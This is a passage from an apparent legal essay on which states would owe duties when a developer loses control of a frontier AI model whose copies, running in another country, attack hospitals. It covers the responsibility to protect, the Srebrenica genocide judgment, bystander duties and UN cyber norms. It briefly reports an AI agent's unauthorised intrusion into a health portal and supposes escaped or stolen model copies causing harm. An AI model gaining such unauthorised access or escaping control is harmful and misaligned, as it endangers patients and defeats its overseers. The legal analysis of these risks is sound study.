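The failure test also changed, from "unwilling or unable" in 2001 to "manifestly fail" in 2005. This matters for state A, which may have met its duty of due diligence even though the attack continues. Under the 2001 wording, A's inability would be enough, whether or not A was to blame. The 2005 wording mentions neither inability nor fault, and a government can manifestly fail to protect people while trying as hard as it can. So the better reading is probably that C would not have to prove A was negligent before the task could pass to others.

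However, "manifestly" requires the failure to be plain to see. Mass killing often meets that requirement, because refugees cross borders and journalists find bodies. Failures to secure AI models have been much less visible. Australia, for example, learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it.

In 2009 Ban Ki-moon, Annan's successor, reorganised the doctrine into three pillars. Pillar one is the state's responsibility to its own population. Pillar two is international help, such as training or early warning, for states that are trying to meet that responsibility. Pillar three is a timely and decisive response when a state manifestly fails to meet it. Outsiders can offer help before a collapse, because the pillars do not have to be applied in sequence. Only pillar three has the form of a residual duty. Pillar two is closer to ordinary assistance, because the state receiving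 it may be coping well.

### Whether the outsiders are legally bound

Governments said that they were prepared to act when national authorities manifestly fail, wording that left them the option of not acting. Popular accounts often go further and say that outsiders have a duty. Global Issues' *Responsibility to Protect* (2025), for example, states that the international community "has a duty to act" in such cases.

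The United Nations calls the two paragraphs a political commitment that rests on legal obligations found elsewhere, in treaties and customary law. Who is legally bound therefore depends on those obligations. A state's duty to its own people is well established, but the duties of everyone else are weak, and the legal dispute is about how much they require.

#### Pellet's freedom

The French international lawyer Alain Pellet, in a 2011 conference talk, *What Normativity for the Responsibility to Protect?*, treats the two halves of the doctrine separately. He has little doubt that a state's duty to protect its own population is customary law. States often violate this duty, but Pellet argues that the violations do not disprove the rule, because states that commit atrocities do not claim that atrocities are lawful, and other states condemn them. States have a negative duty not to commit these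 crimes and a positive duty of diligence to follow policies that meet their population's basic needs.

The international community has what Pellet calls a "second rank duty", a safety net under which it should step in for a state that is unwilling to act, or stop one that is itself committing the crimes. But he describes this duty as soft, and in the end as "a freedom". States may demand that the offending government stop, and may perhaps take lawful measures against it, but no law requires them to. The Security Council may treat the situation as a threat to peace and impose binding measures, but it does not have to, and its permanent members have no legal obligation to withhold their vetoes. Pellet says the community has the means to act and lacks only the political will, which is not illegal.

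Applied to a lost model, Pellet's second rank duty permits outsiders to help but does not oblige them to, despite its name. It still gives a population in danger what he calls a claim, though not a legal right to be rescued, and it means that outsiders who help by lawful means can no longer be accused of meddling in another country's internal affairs. He also concedes in a footnote that states must cooperate to end serious breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, from which no state may depart. That is a real legal duty, but it requires only cooperation and does not specify what any particular state must do.

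Pellet regretted his own conclusion and thought the law might change. He compared the responsibility to protect in 2011 with the self-determination of colonial peoples in 1954, which traditional lawyers dismissed at the time as an aspiration. The General Assembly proclaimed self-determination a right in 1960.

#### Peters's duty of the Security Council

Pellet cites Anne Peters's 2009 article *Humanity as the A and Ω of Sovereignty* with approval on the state's own duty, but Peters goes further than he does on the duties of outsiders. She argues that, under strict conditions, the Security Council itself has a legal duty to act. Her premise is that sovereignty exists for the sake of human beings. If so, it is hard to see why the body that can override sovereignty should be entirely free to let people die.

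This is a good moral argument, and unlike most versions of the doctrine, it identifies a specific body that would have the duty. But the law gives the Council a power, and the purpose of that power does not by itself create a duty to use it. A police force also exists to protect people, but that does not mean it breaks the law whenever it fails to send officers.

#### Nollkaemper's excused bystanders

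In *'Failures to protect' in international law*, André Nollkaemper (2015) thinks the blame that outsiders now attract after every mass atrocity is often morally fair but has almost no legal basis. The responsibility to protect presupposes existing obligations and does not itself create any that bind all states. He finds no sign in state practice, for instance over Darfur or Syria, that governments think a state breaks the law by merely standing by.

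Nollkaemper also claims that international law actively helps bystanders remain bystanders. It forbids states from using force unilaterally and restricts much of what else they could do to another state. A government that stays out of a crisis can therefore plausibly say that it is respecting the law. Nollkaemper accepts that there are good reasons to ban unilateral force, mainly the risk of abuse, but he thinks it makes little sense to criticise states for not using powers they do not have.

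Nollkaemper takes the possibility of a duty on the Security Council more seriously than Pellet does. The UN is a legal person, so general international law binds it. If that law includes a duty to prevent genocide, the duty might extend to the Council, which has better means of prevention than anyone else. But the Council's discretion limits any such duty, and Nollkaemper concludes that the duty cannot oblige the Council to use its power to authorise force. Individual members are not legally responsible for the Council's inaction either, even when their veto caused it.

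#### What the texts support

Pellet and Nollkaemper have the stronger argument about current law. ICISS admitted in 2001 that it was not stating customary law. In 2005 governments attached the words "prepared to" and "case-by-case" to the only part of paragraph 139 that depends on a state's failure, and those words are difficult to read as a standing obligation. The strongest evidence for Peters is that the same paragraph gives the international community a "responsibility" to use peaceful means, and paragraph 138 uses that word for the state's own duty. But Pellet derives the state's duty from custom, so the shared word doesn't establish that both duties are law.

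Later practice has not closed the gap. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2025) lists two General Assembly resolutions from that year which reaffirm the responsibility of states to protect people on their own territory, the part of the doctrine that was never disputed. In June 2025, 20 years after the summit, the Secretary-General told governments that responses to atrocities were often "too little, too late" and inconsistent, as Global Issues reported. One would expect such inconsistency if outsiders are free to act but not obliged to.

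### Cyclone Nargis

In May 2008 France tried to apply the responsibility to protect, a doctrine about mass atrocities, to a natural disaster. Cyclone Nargis had struck Myanmar, leaving about 138,000 people dead or missing. The military government delayed visas for foreign aid workers and restricted relief supplies while survivors lacked food and clean water. Bernard Kouchner, the French foreign minister, suggested that the Security Council invoke the doctrine and authorise the delivery of aid with or without the generals' consent.

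Other governments, including China and Russia, rejected the idea, and the Council did not authorise it. The main legal objection was that the doctrine governments had agreed to in 2005 covered four crimes, not natural disasters such as cyclones. Aid eventually reached more survivors after Ban Ki-moon and Myanmar's neighbours negotiated with the generals.

Under the 2001 report, Kouchner would have had a strong case that the threshold for intervention was met. Paragraph 4.20 describes almost exactly this situation, an overwhelming natural catastrophe in which the government will neither cope nor let others help. ICISS would still have asked whether force was a last resort and likely to do more good than harm. The proposal failed to meet the threshold only because governments had removed natural catastrophes from the doctrine three years earlier.

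Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired ICISS, suggested a way to apply the doctrine despite the narrower text. He argued that deliberately withholding help from hundreds of thousands of storm survivors might be a crime against humanity, in which case the doctrine would apply to the generals' conduct. This argument depends on the government's response rather than the cause of the disaster, so it could also be made about a lost AI model. However, it would cover only a government that knowingly lets its people die, not one that is merely slow, incompetent or helpless.

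### An escaped model and the four crimes

Neither the 2001 report nor the 2005 paragraphs mention AI, so applying the doctrine to a lost model is an inference from their wording. The 2005 wording does not cover accidents, because it is limited to four kinds of atrocity. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. War crimes require an armed conflict. Crimes against humanity require a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and ethnic cleansing means driving a group out of an area. A developer that accidentally leaves a test machine connected to the internet commits none of these, regardless of how many people are hurt.

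The responsibility to protect might apply if somebody stole the weights and used copies of the model to attack hospitals. That could be a war crime if it happened during a war, and a sustained campaign against civilians by an organised group could amount to a crime against humanity in peacetime. But the doctrine would then apply because of the attack, and would apply equally if the group had used explosives. It would be harder to apply if no human was directing the copies, because these crimes require a perpetrator with a particular state of mind, and no court has decided whether software can have one.

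Governments could in principle add a fifth category, but there is reason to expect resistance. In an earlier version of his chapter, Nollkaemper reads the reduction to four crimes as making the principle more legal, because it tied the doctrine to wrongs that international law already recognised. A new category for dangerous technology would weaken that connection. States have not agreed on anything about frontier AI comparable to the ban on genocide. The best candidate, the no-harm rule, is a duty of diligence, and some governments dispute its application to software.

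A fifth category would also not solve a deeper problem. The doctrine gives primary responsibility to the state where the victims live, but with a lost model the primary duty falls on the state where the danger began. Paragraph 138 covers each state's own populations, and the people at risk in the invented case are patients in C, so the doctrine, strictly applied, makes C the primary holder. A's failure to control D would not trigger residual responsibility, which would depend on whether C was manifestly failing to protect its own patients.

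That question does not suit a government whose hospitals are under attack. The doctrine deals with governments that harm their people or block outside help, as Myanmar's generals did. C wants help, and any state may help it on C's territory without a special doctrine. The obstacle is A, which will not share what D knows, or B, which will not shut down the servers. The 2001 version of the doctrine had a trigger for danger to people outside a state, which would have covered this case, but governments did not keep it.

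The doctrine fits better when a model endangers people in its home state as well as abroad. If A ignored an escaped model that was killing A's citizens, it would be failing the population it must protect under pillar one. In the extreme case, a model threatens human extinction, and every government is responsible for some of the potential victims. Even then, the doctrine would apply only if the deaths involved one of the four crimes.

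The Security Council is a further difficulty, because the United States, home to most of the leading developers, is a permanent member and could veto action against itself. ICISS thought the risk of a major war would probably rule out military action against any permanent member or other major power, even if every other condition were met. It accepted this double standard, arguing that being unable to intervene in every case is no reason never to intervene, and it wanted sanctions and other pressure to remain possible against powerful states. Under the 2005 text, though, collective sanctions also go through the Council, where a permanent member can veto them.

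### The pattern without the doctrine

Even if the doctrine does not apply, its structure might still be useful. One party has the task first, a test determines when it has failed, and another party then takes over. Child protection works this way, and the International Criminal Court works similarly. As Pellet points out, states have the primary duty to prosecute international crimes, and the Court can step in only if a state is unwilling or genuinely unable to do so. The pattern is therefore compatible with binding law. Whether it would work for AI depends on how well the first party, the test for failure and the party that takes over can be defined.

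ICISS had practical reasons for giving primary responsibility to the state whose people are affected. That state usually understands the problem best, can do most about it, and has citizens who will hold it to account. The first two reasons carry over to AI quite well, although they give the task to different states. They point at first to D and A, which have the logs, the engineers and the power to stop the training, and increasingly to B once copies are running abroad, because B can switch off the machines. Accountability carries over less well, because C's patients cannot vote in A or B.

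Whether a party is unwilling or unable is a better test for AI than whether it has broken the law, because C can establish it sooner. But somebody has to judge whether the test is met, and ICISS found no good solution to this even for mass killing. It wanted reports from a universally respected and impartial source. The International Committee of the Red Cross was the obvious candidate but absolutely refused, because it has to stay out of political decisions to be able to work in every country. ICISS settled for reports by UN agencies and credible private organisations, and fact-finding missions sent by the Secretary-General or the Security Council. AI also lacks an impartial source. The outsiders who examined the Hugging Face intrusion came at OpenAI's invitation and worked within its terms, and a company that had lost control might not invite anyone.

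A low threshold for outside responsibility also has a drawback. Nollkaemper observes that a state may consider itself relieved of its task once outsiders step in, while the outsiders keep deferring to the state because the task is primarily its own. Each can then wait for the other. The remedy is to say clearly that the state's primary duty continues. The Security Council did this in 2011, when its resolution authorising military action in Libya also reiterated Libya's own responsibility.

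**The fallback holder.** When parents neglect a child, the law names the local authority that must take over. When a state fails to prosecute, the fallback is a particular court with a prosecutor. The responsibility to protect breaks this pattern by assigning the task to the international community, and it is doubtful whether that is an agent at all. Nollkaemper calls the result a problem of many hands, because the more parties share a responsibility, the harder it is to say that any one of them failed. E could reply to C, perhaps correctly in each case, that a dozen other states also do business with D, that the Council has not met, and that A ought to go first.

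The doctrine applies even less to a rival developer. ICISS mentioned the business community among those with a role in preventing conflict, but it gave the residual responsibility to states. Nothing in the doctrine would require a rival with the only working detector to hand it over.

Some of ICISS's practical advice would still be sensible for a state that chose to act. Outsiders should try less intrusive measures before more intrusive ones, and should not act if they are likely to make matters worse. E should therefore ask D for information before threatening to cut off D's chips, and should not cut them off if D needs the computing power to find the copies. ICISS did not require states to try every peaceful option before using force if they had reasonable grounds to believe the untried ones would fail. That allowance would matter even more in an attack by software, which could spread before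 diplomats had time to meet.

But this is advice about how to use a freedom. To bind E, C would need a rule that singles E out because of some fact about E, such as its influence over D. The International Court of Justice had already moved toward such a rule for genocide in 2007.

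## When an individual outside state is bound to act

The International Court of Justice (2007) ruled that a state can break the law by failing to use its influence over killers in another country. The case concerned Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys in July 1995. Bosnia had sued Yugoslavia, the Bosnian Serbs' main backer, and Serbia later took its place in the case.

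### The duty to prevent genocide

The Court cleared Serbia of the most serious charges, finding that it had neither committed genocide nor been complicit in it. An accomplice must at least know what the killers intend, and the Bosnian Serb leaders had decided on the massacre only shortly before they carried it out. Bosnia could not prove that anyone had told the government in Belgrade. But the judges found, by 12 votes to 3, that Serbia had broken a separate duty to prevent genocide under Article I of the Genocide Convention.

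A state's duty to prevent genocide begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, even if it is not certain. The state must then use all means reasonably available to it. How much it must do depends above all on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the genocide, which varies with its distance from the events and its political and other links to those people. It may act only as far as international law allows. The state breaks the duty if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power that might have helped, but it does not have to succeed.

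Serbia had a poor case under this test. It had given the Bosnian Serbs political, military and financial support for years, and the Court found that no other party to the Convention had comparable influence over them. On 14 July 1995, during the killings, the European Union's negotiator Carl Bildt told President Slobodan Milošević in Belgrade that he was seriously concerned about Srebrenica. The government could not have known how large the massacre would be, but it could hardly have been unaware of the risk, and Serbia did not show that it had tried to prevent the killings.

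The judgment is also relevant to the excuses that state E, which controls D's chips and cloud services, might offer to C, the state whose hospitals are under attack. The Court held that a state cannot defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might succeed where one could not. If the same rule applied to AI, E could not excuse itself by pointing out that a dozen other states also do business with D. Nor could E wait for the Security Council to act, since the duty to prevent genocide continues after someone refers the matter to the UN.

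The Court was more lenient about compensation. Nobody could show that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had acted, so Bosnia received a declaration that Serbia had broken its duty, but no compensation. A state that fails to act can therefore be in breach even if acting would have made no difference, though that can relieve it of paying any compensation.

This duty can bind outside states, but it is independent rather than residual. Bosnia had to prove what Serbia knew and could have done, without having to prove that another government had failed first.

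### Why the duty does not extend to AI

The Court said it was not setting a rule for every duty of prevention. It mentioned treaties that require states to prevent torture, terrorist bombings, and attacks on diplomats and UN staff, and said that each treaty's wording determines what it requires. It also declined to decide whether states have any general duty to stop others from violating international law.

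Serbia was bound to act because it had promised in a treaty to prevent genocide. States have made no similar promise about frontier AI. One can argue that they should, and that each state's duties could sensibly depend on its influence over the developer. But the Court's 2007 test was binding because of the treaty, so it does not by itself oblige a state to act on a lost model today.

The Convention would apply directly if somebody used a stolen model to commit genocide. Even then, E would be in a very different position from Serbia, because the influence that counts is over the people committing the genocide, and E's influence is over D, from whom they stole the model. E might still have to press D for information that would help find the copies, if that was a reasonable way to hinder the killers.

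According to Longobardo (2025), in *The Monetary Gold Principle and States’ Obligations*, only two duties clearly bind states to act against another state's atrocities. They are the duty to prevent genocide and the duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law, which protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded in war. If B and C were at war and B's army used copies of the model against C's hospitals, this second duty could bind states with influence over B. The basis for a duty on outside states to act against crimes against humanity is weaker. No treaty contains a general duty to prevent these crimes, and Longobardo reads the International Law Commission's draft on the subject as doing little to bind one state to act against another's crimes.

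The Monetary Gold principle, a procedural rule mentioned in the title of Longobardo's article, affects whether C could take E to court. Under this principle, the International Court of Justice should not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the legal position of a state that is not taking part. Nicaragua faced this problem in 2024 when it accused Germany of failing to prevent genocide and violations of humanitarian law in Gaza, because Israel was not a party to the case. The Court refused Nicaragua's request for emergency measures that April without discussing the principle.

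Longobardo thinks such cases can go ahead because the bystander's awareness of a serious risk triggers the duty, and the Court can examine that awareness without judging the absent state. He does not discuss residual duties, but his argument implies that the Court could judge E without judging A, the home state, if E's duty depended on what E itself knew. If the duty existed only because A had broken its own, the Court would have to judge A first, and A could block the case by not taking part.

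The main obstacle to Longobardo's argument is the 2007 judgment itself, which held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if a genocide happens. That seems to require a finding against whoever committed it. Longobardo criticises this part of the judgment as inconsistent with a duty of conduct. He has a point, since a state that ignores a grave warning has behaved just as badly even if no genocide follows.

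### Hakimi's test for bystanders

The Court avoided giving a general account of when a state must protect people from someone else's abuse. Hakimi (2010) attempts one in *State Bystander Responsibility*. She draws it mainly from human rights law, where treaties and courts have created many such duties without explaining what they have in common. She argues that whether a state is bound depends on its relationship with the abuser and the kind of harm, and that a bound state must take reasonable measures to restrain the abuser.

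#### The relationship with the abuser

Hakimi starts with the abuser because the victims' need for protection does not determine which state has to provide it. C's patients need help just as much from E as from any other country. A state that polices somebody may also violate that person's rights, and policing someone abroad interferes with another government. So deciding whether a state is bound to act requires asking whether it is desirable for that state to exercise power over that actor.

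A state is usually bound to act against private actors on its own territory, which is B's position as host of the servers. The duty changes somewhat if the actor is a foreign government. In 2006 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, considered what European states should have done about secret CIA detention on their soil. It reasoned that the duty to restrain private abusers applied even more strongly to foreign agents. Hakimi accepts that the European states had a duty but rejects this reasoning, because international law discourages governments from policing each other. On her view, if another country's intelligence service were running the copies in B, B could reasonably begin with diplomatic pressure, but it should treat private thieves as criminals.

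A state usually has no duty to restrain actors abroad. Hakimi recognises one important exception, for a state that has *substantially enabled* the abuser. She finds it in *Bosnia v. Serbia* and in *Ilaşcu*, a 2004 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for abuses by separatists in Moldova who survived because of Russian military, economic and political support. The support must be considerable, and money alone is not enough, but the state need not have taken part in the particular abuse.

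This reading of *Bosnia v. Serbia* is narrower than the judgment suggests. The Court referred to Serbia's *capacity* to influence the killers, which a state can have without having helped them. It also listed geographical distance as a factor, which has little to do with whether Serbia had enabled anyone. Hakimi replies that the Court measured capacity partly by legal criteria, which make sense only if the question is what a state *should* do. For genocide, the Court's wording seems the better guide.

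Outside genocide, Hakimi has good reasons to be wary of making a state's duty to act depend on its capacity. Such a test would make the most powerful states responsible for abuses all over the world with which they had no connection. It would also let a government avoid the duty by never acquiring the means to help. With AI, a few countries with advanced laboratories would have nearly all the obligations, and the others would have a reason not to develop expertise.

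Whether E is bound to act depends largely on which test applies. Under a capacity test, E's leverage over D supports a duty to act. Under Hakimi's test, an ordinary sale of chips to a lawful company is very different from what Serbia did, and E has given the thieves nothing. E would be closer to the exception if its government had funded, trained and equipped the group that stole the model.

In an intermediate case, a cloud company from E owns the servers in B. Some UN human rights bodies have claimed that states must restrain their companies wherever those companies operate. Hakimi thought in 2010 that practice did not yet support this claim, although it fits her emphasis on relationships.

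The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan has argued for a wider moral duty. He reasons that an atrocity bad enough to override the sovereignty of the state where it occurs should also oblige other states to end it. Hakimi answers that a government's failure may justify overriding its own sovereignty, but not necessarily that of other states. In the invented case, A's neglect of D might justify pressure on A, but E could still ask why it has to sacrifice its trade.

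#### The kind of harm

Hakimi applies the duty only to conduct that causes serious physical or psychological harm or that affects people because they belong to a vulnerable group. She acknowledges exceptions, such as a judgment that Germany had failed to protect Princess Caroline of Monaco from intrusive photographers, but treats them as outliers.

Hakimi's test depends on how serious the harm is. Switching off ventilators clearly qualifies. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal almost certainly does not, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's records. A theft of psychiatric files followed by blackmail would be a harder case, and might qualify because of the psychological harm. The test suits software better than the 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm, which apply poorly to software because they require physical consequences.

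#### What counts as reasonable restraint

Two cases of domestic violence show how hard Hakimi thinks a bound state must try.

In *Opuz v. Turkey*, a man repeatedly and seriously injured his wife and her mother. The authorities often dropped the charges, and once gave him only a modest fine. He eventually killed his mother-in-law, and a court released him while his appeal was pending, although he was still threatening his former wife. The European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible, and Hakimi agrees. In *Yildirim v. Austria*, a man threatened his wife and later killed her. Before the killing, the authorities had issued restraining orders and filed charges against him, but as far as they knew, he had never hurt her. A UN committee held Austria responsible for not detaining him, and Hakimi considers that decision a mistake.

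If B opens an investigation and orders the hosting company to disconnect the machines, but the thieves move the copies first, B is roughly in Austria's position. If B writes an occasional letter to the company while the attacks continue for weeks, it is in Turkey's. The more serious and widespread the harm, the more B has to do. Hakimi is less sure that a poor state may do less than a rich one, because human rights bodies have resisted the idea, though she thinks they should accept it. In her view, the duty never requires military force.

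#### Is there a general rule at all?

An objection to Hakimi is that each duty comes from a particular treaty or custom, so nobody can combine them into a general rule that applies where no treaty or custom exists. The 2007 judgment supports this objection, since the Court said that the content of a duty to prevent depends on the wording of the instrument.

Hakimi replies that the sources change and that the duties in them are similar enough to compare. The Genocide Convention is a good example of such change. Shortly before the 2007 judgment, one scholar called it "extreme" to claim that the Convention obliged states to prevent genocide outside their own territory. The Court then held that it did. Hakimi argues that judges and governments have to interpret vague duties anyway, and that they would do so more consistently if they knew what the duties have in common.

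This persuasively defends the framework as a guide to interpretation. However, the Court in 2007 was interpreting a text in which states had undertaken to prevent genocide. Hakimi also admits that she is partly describing the law and partly trying to "nudge" it. She suggests extending the framework beyond human rights to fields such as terrorism and investment, where other rules already define the misconduct that states must suppress.

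No such rule defines what outside states must suppress when a company loses a model, so the framework cannot by itself make an ordinary chip supplier responsible for D's model. It can help determine how much B must do, because B already has a duty as the host. If the copies are killing people, it can also help a court decide whether E's links with the attackers bring E within human rights law.

### Duties owed to everyone

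The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility contain two rules that do not depend on a special relationship. Article 41 sets out what all states owe when one of them commits a particularly grave breach, and Article 48 allows states that were not injured to complain about certain breaches.

#### Article 41 and serious breaches

Article 41 requires states to cooperate, by lawful means, to end a serious breach of a peremptory norm. It also forbids them to recognise the resulting situation as lawful or to help maintain it. Article 40 defines a breach as serious if it involves a gross or systematic failure by the responsible state to meet its obligation.

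A failure to secure a model would rarely meet this test. The breach has to be a state's, so D's conduct doesn't count unless it is attributable to A. A may have breached its own duty of due diligence, but that duty is not a peremptory norm. The accepted examples of such norms are prohibitions on acts such as genocide, slavery, torture and aggression. If A has done everything diligence requires, there is no breach to end.

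The Commission's 1976 draft included a closer category, the "international crimes" of states, which could include massive pollution of the atmosphere or the seas. A government recklessly letting a dangerous model loose might have seemed comparable, but the Commission dropped the category before it finished the articles.

Article 41 could still apply if A deliberately used the model to wage a war of aggression or attack a civilian population. E and every other state would then have to stop helping to maintain the situation, which might well mean no longer supplying A with computing power. The positive duty to cooperate is less certain. Pellet treats it as law, but Hakimi points out that the Commission's commentary acknowledged doubts about it. She regards it as at most a soft duty not to obstruct joint efforts.

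A different article on assistance, Article 16, applies to breaches of norms that are not peremptory. Under this article, which the International Court of Justice described as custom in 2007, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act. If A were using the model against C and E kept supplying chips to the data centres, knowing what they were for, E could be responsible for its own help. But if A has merely neglected to supervise D, it is hard to see how E's chips contribute to that neglect. In any case, E could comply with Article 16 by ending its assistance, without doing anything to rescue C.

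#### Article 48 and the right to complain

Under Article 48, a state that has suffered no injury may invoke another state's responsibility if the duty breached is owed to the international community as a whole, or if it is owed to a group of states that includes the uninjured state and protects the group's collective interest. That state can demand that the breach stop, ask for assurances that it won't happen again, and claim reparation on behalf of the victims.

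The test for Article 48 is easier to meet, because a duty owed to all need not be peremptory. The International Court of Justice held in its climate opinion that the customary duty to protect the climate from emissions is owed to all. One could argue by analogy that A owes everyone a duty to contain a model that could endanger everyone. The analogy is fairly good for a model that could cause a global pandemic, since no country could consider itself safe. It is weaker for an attack on one country's hospitals, which resembles *Trail Smelter*, where the duty was owed to a particular neighbour.

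States could remove the doubt with a treaty. If a group of them agreed to secure their frontier models for their common protection, each member could invoke a breach by any other, even if the lost model had harmed only one of them.

Article 48 gives an uninvolved state the *right* to hold A to account on C's behalf, but the state breaks no law by keeping quiet. Whether it may also use countermeasures is a separate and disputed question. Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take to make another state stop its breach.

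### The UN's cyber norms

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 norms for how states should use information and communications technology. Two of them fit the invented case better than any treaty does.

Under Norm 13(c), states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with such technology. The norm resembles the *Corfu Channel* rule, but it is limited to "internationally wrongful" acts, which only states and other subjects of international law can commit. If private thieves are running the copies and no state is behind them, B could reply that nobody on its territory has committed such an act.

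Norm 13(h) avoids the problem because it applies even when the attack is not a state's wrongful act. Under it, states should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under malicious attack, and to appropriate requests to mitigate such attacks when the attacks come from their own territory. C can therefore send requests to B, where the servers are, and also to E or to a country with no connection to the affair. Of the provisions discussed here, this is the only one under which an uninvolved state should help a victim even if there has been no atrocity.

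Guidance from the United Nations (2021) asks states to respond, but does not ask for a particular form of help. It also expects a host state to take reasonable steps within its capacity to end an attack it knows about, but does not expect it to monitor everything on its networks.

The norms are voluntary, so a state that ignores them may look bad but does not break international law unless it also violates a binding rule. Governments have nevertheless agreed that they should be guided by the UN reports containing the norms, as the United Nations (2025) working group recalled when it finished its talks. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, observes that diplomats still mix voluntary expectations with binding rules when they discuss how states should behave, which makes it easy to overstate what B and E owe.

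The norms could still matter legally, though indirectly. Suppose C sends B a request under norm 13(h), listing the addresses of the machines and the hospitals under attack. The norm does not legally oblige B to answer, but B can no longer claim not to know what is happening on its territory, and *Corfu Channel* requires knowledge. A refusal to reply would also be useful evidence that B had not been diligent.

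### What each state would owe

The table applies these rules to the invented case, in which copies of D's model are running in B and damaging hospitals in C. It assumes that private thieves control the copies and that there is no war or genocide. Every entry is an inference, because no international court has applied any of the binding rules to a lost AI model.

| State | Source of any duty | Knowledge needed | What it requires | How firm it is |
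|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, the host | The *Corfu Channel* rule on the use of territory; norms 13(c) and 13(h) | B knows of the attack, or would know if it were reasonably vigilant | Investigate, disconnect the servers if possible, warn and cooperate with C | The rule binds B, but some governments dispute how it applies to software; the norms do not bind |
| C, the victim | The right to life of people in C | C knows, or ought to know, of a serious threat to life | Warn and protect hospitals, arrange other care, ask B to act | Firm; C need not succeed |
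| E, the supplier | None that clearly applies; possibly human rights law, if E substantially enabled the attackers; norm 13(h) if C asks for help | For an enabling state, awareness of a serious danger; for the norm, a request | Use lawful influence over the attackers; respond to C's request | Weak on these facts; the norm does not bind |
| An uninvolved state | Norm 13(h) if C asks for help | A request | Respond, and help if it can | Does not bind; Article 48 may also give it a right to complain about A |

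C's duty to its own people has the strongest legal basis, even though C is the victim. *Ilaşcu* shows how that duty might work when a government cannot reach the source of the danger. The European Court of Human Rights found that Moldova still had to take the measures available to it, even though it had lost control of the region where separatists were holding people. Hakimi reads the case as accepting weaker measures than those expected of a state in full control. C cannot send its police to disconnect a server in B, but it can isolate hospital networks, move patients and press B to act. C would fail its own patients if it did none of this because it blamed A for the attack.

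B's duty is nearly as strong if the *Corfu Channel* rule covers attacks by software. Britain's doubts about a specific rule for cyberspace matter less here than they would in a spying case, because people are dying in hospitals. B could object that it did not know about the attacks, that it lacked the technical means to stop them, or that disconnecting the servers would cut off thousands of innocent customers. The first objection fails once C has sent good evidence. The others affect which measures are reasonable, and B would have to explain why it could not isolate the machines or ask for help.

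Neither duty is residual, because neither depends on A's failure. C has a claim against B even if A did its best from the beginning. This partly solves the problem that harm can continue after a home state has met its duty.

The solution is only partial because software moves easily. B may disconnect the servers promptly, but the copies may then reappear in another country. B has met its duty, and C must alert the next host and wait for it to act. The copies could remain for a long time in a state that has no functioning government or quietly supports the thieves. E may have the best engineers and the most influence over D, but no binding rule clearly requires E to use either unless it enabled the attackers. C would then depend on what E and other states are willing and legally allowed to do.

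## What outside states may lawfully do, from notice and help to force

State E, which supplies D's chips and cloud services, probably has no duty to protect C's hospitals from the copies running in B. The law still allows E to do a good deal to help, and allows C to do more. Their options range from a warning, which needs nobody's permission, to military force, which is nearly always illegal.

### Warning the states at risk

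The best model for a duty to warn is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in September 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster. When the reactor exploded on 26 April, the Soviet government kept quiet for more than two days, and other countries began to find out only when workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Under the convention, a state must immediately tell other states the time, place and nature of an accident under its jurisdiction if radioactive material may cross the border and endanger them. This duty applies even if the installation is privately owned.

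A similar treaty for AI would oblige A to warn C as soon as A learned that D had lost the model. The duty in the 1986 convention falls on the state responsible for the installation, so Sweden, which had detected another country's accident, would have been free to keep its readings to itself. Likewise, if E's security services found the copies first, E would be permitted but not required to tell C.

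An AI treaty would also be harder to enforce than a nuclear one. Instruments in other countries can detect fallout, so a government that hides a nuclear accident is likely to be caught. Australia had no similar way to detect the Medicare breach and had to wait for OpenAI's email.

The closest AI equivalent is a channel that the United States and China announced on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The White House said the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), they also established a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The announcement gave no starting date for the channel, and as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)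 points out, it did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

In mid-November the channel was still a plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that month that the two countries were establishing it so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still called the channel "proposed" on 12 November, so presumably it had not yet carried any warnings.

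The two governments still have to agree on what counts as serious. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one in Australia would require a warning under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's.

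Triolo also thinks both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. This seems right, because A can't pass on what D hasn't told it. The channel also gives C no right to hear anything unless C is one of the two countries.

### Asking for help

A second treaty from September 1986 covers assistance after a nuclear accident. A state may ask any other party for help, even if the accident began abroad. A state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it may decline. If the same rule covered AI, E would break the law by ignoring C's request for engineers, but not by refusing it.

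Both treaties cover only nuclear and radiological emergencies. They would apply if the copies damaged a reactor, but only because of the radiation. The International Law Commission (2016) has drafted broader articles on protecting people in disasters, which deliberately include disasters caused by humans. They define a disaster as a calamitous event, or series of events, that seriously disrupts the functioning of society by causing widespread loss of life, great suffering, mass displacement or large-scale damage.

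The Commission set this threshold high, partly to exclude political and economic crises. The Medicare breach falls far below it. An attack that disabled two hospitals for an afternoon would probably fall below it too, but one that disabled most of C's hospitals and killed many patients could meet it. Since a series of events can count as one disaster, C could also combine smaller attacks that would not qualify individually.

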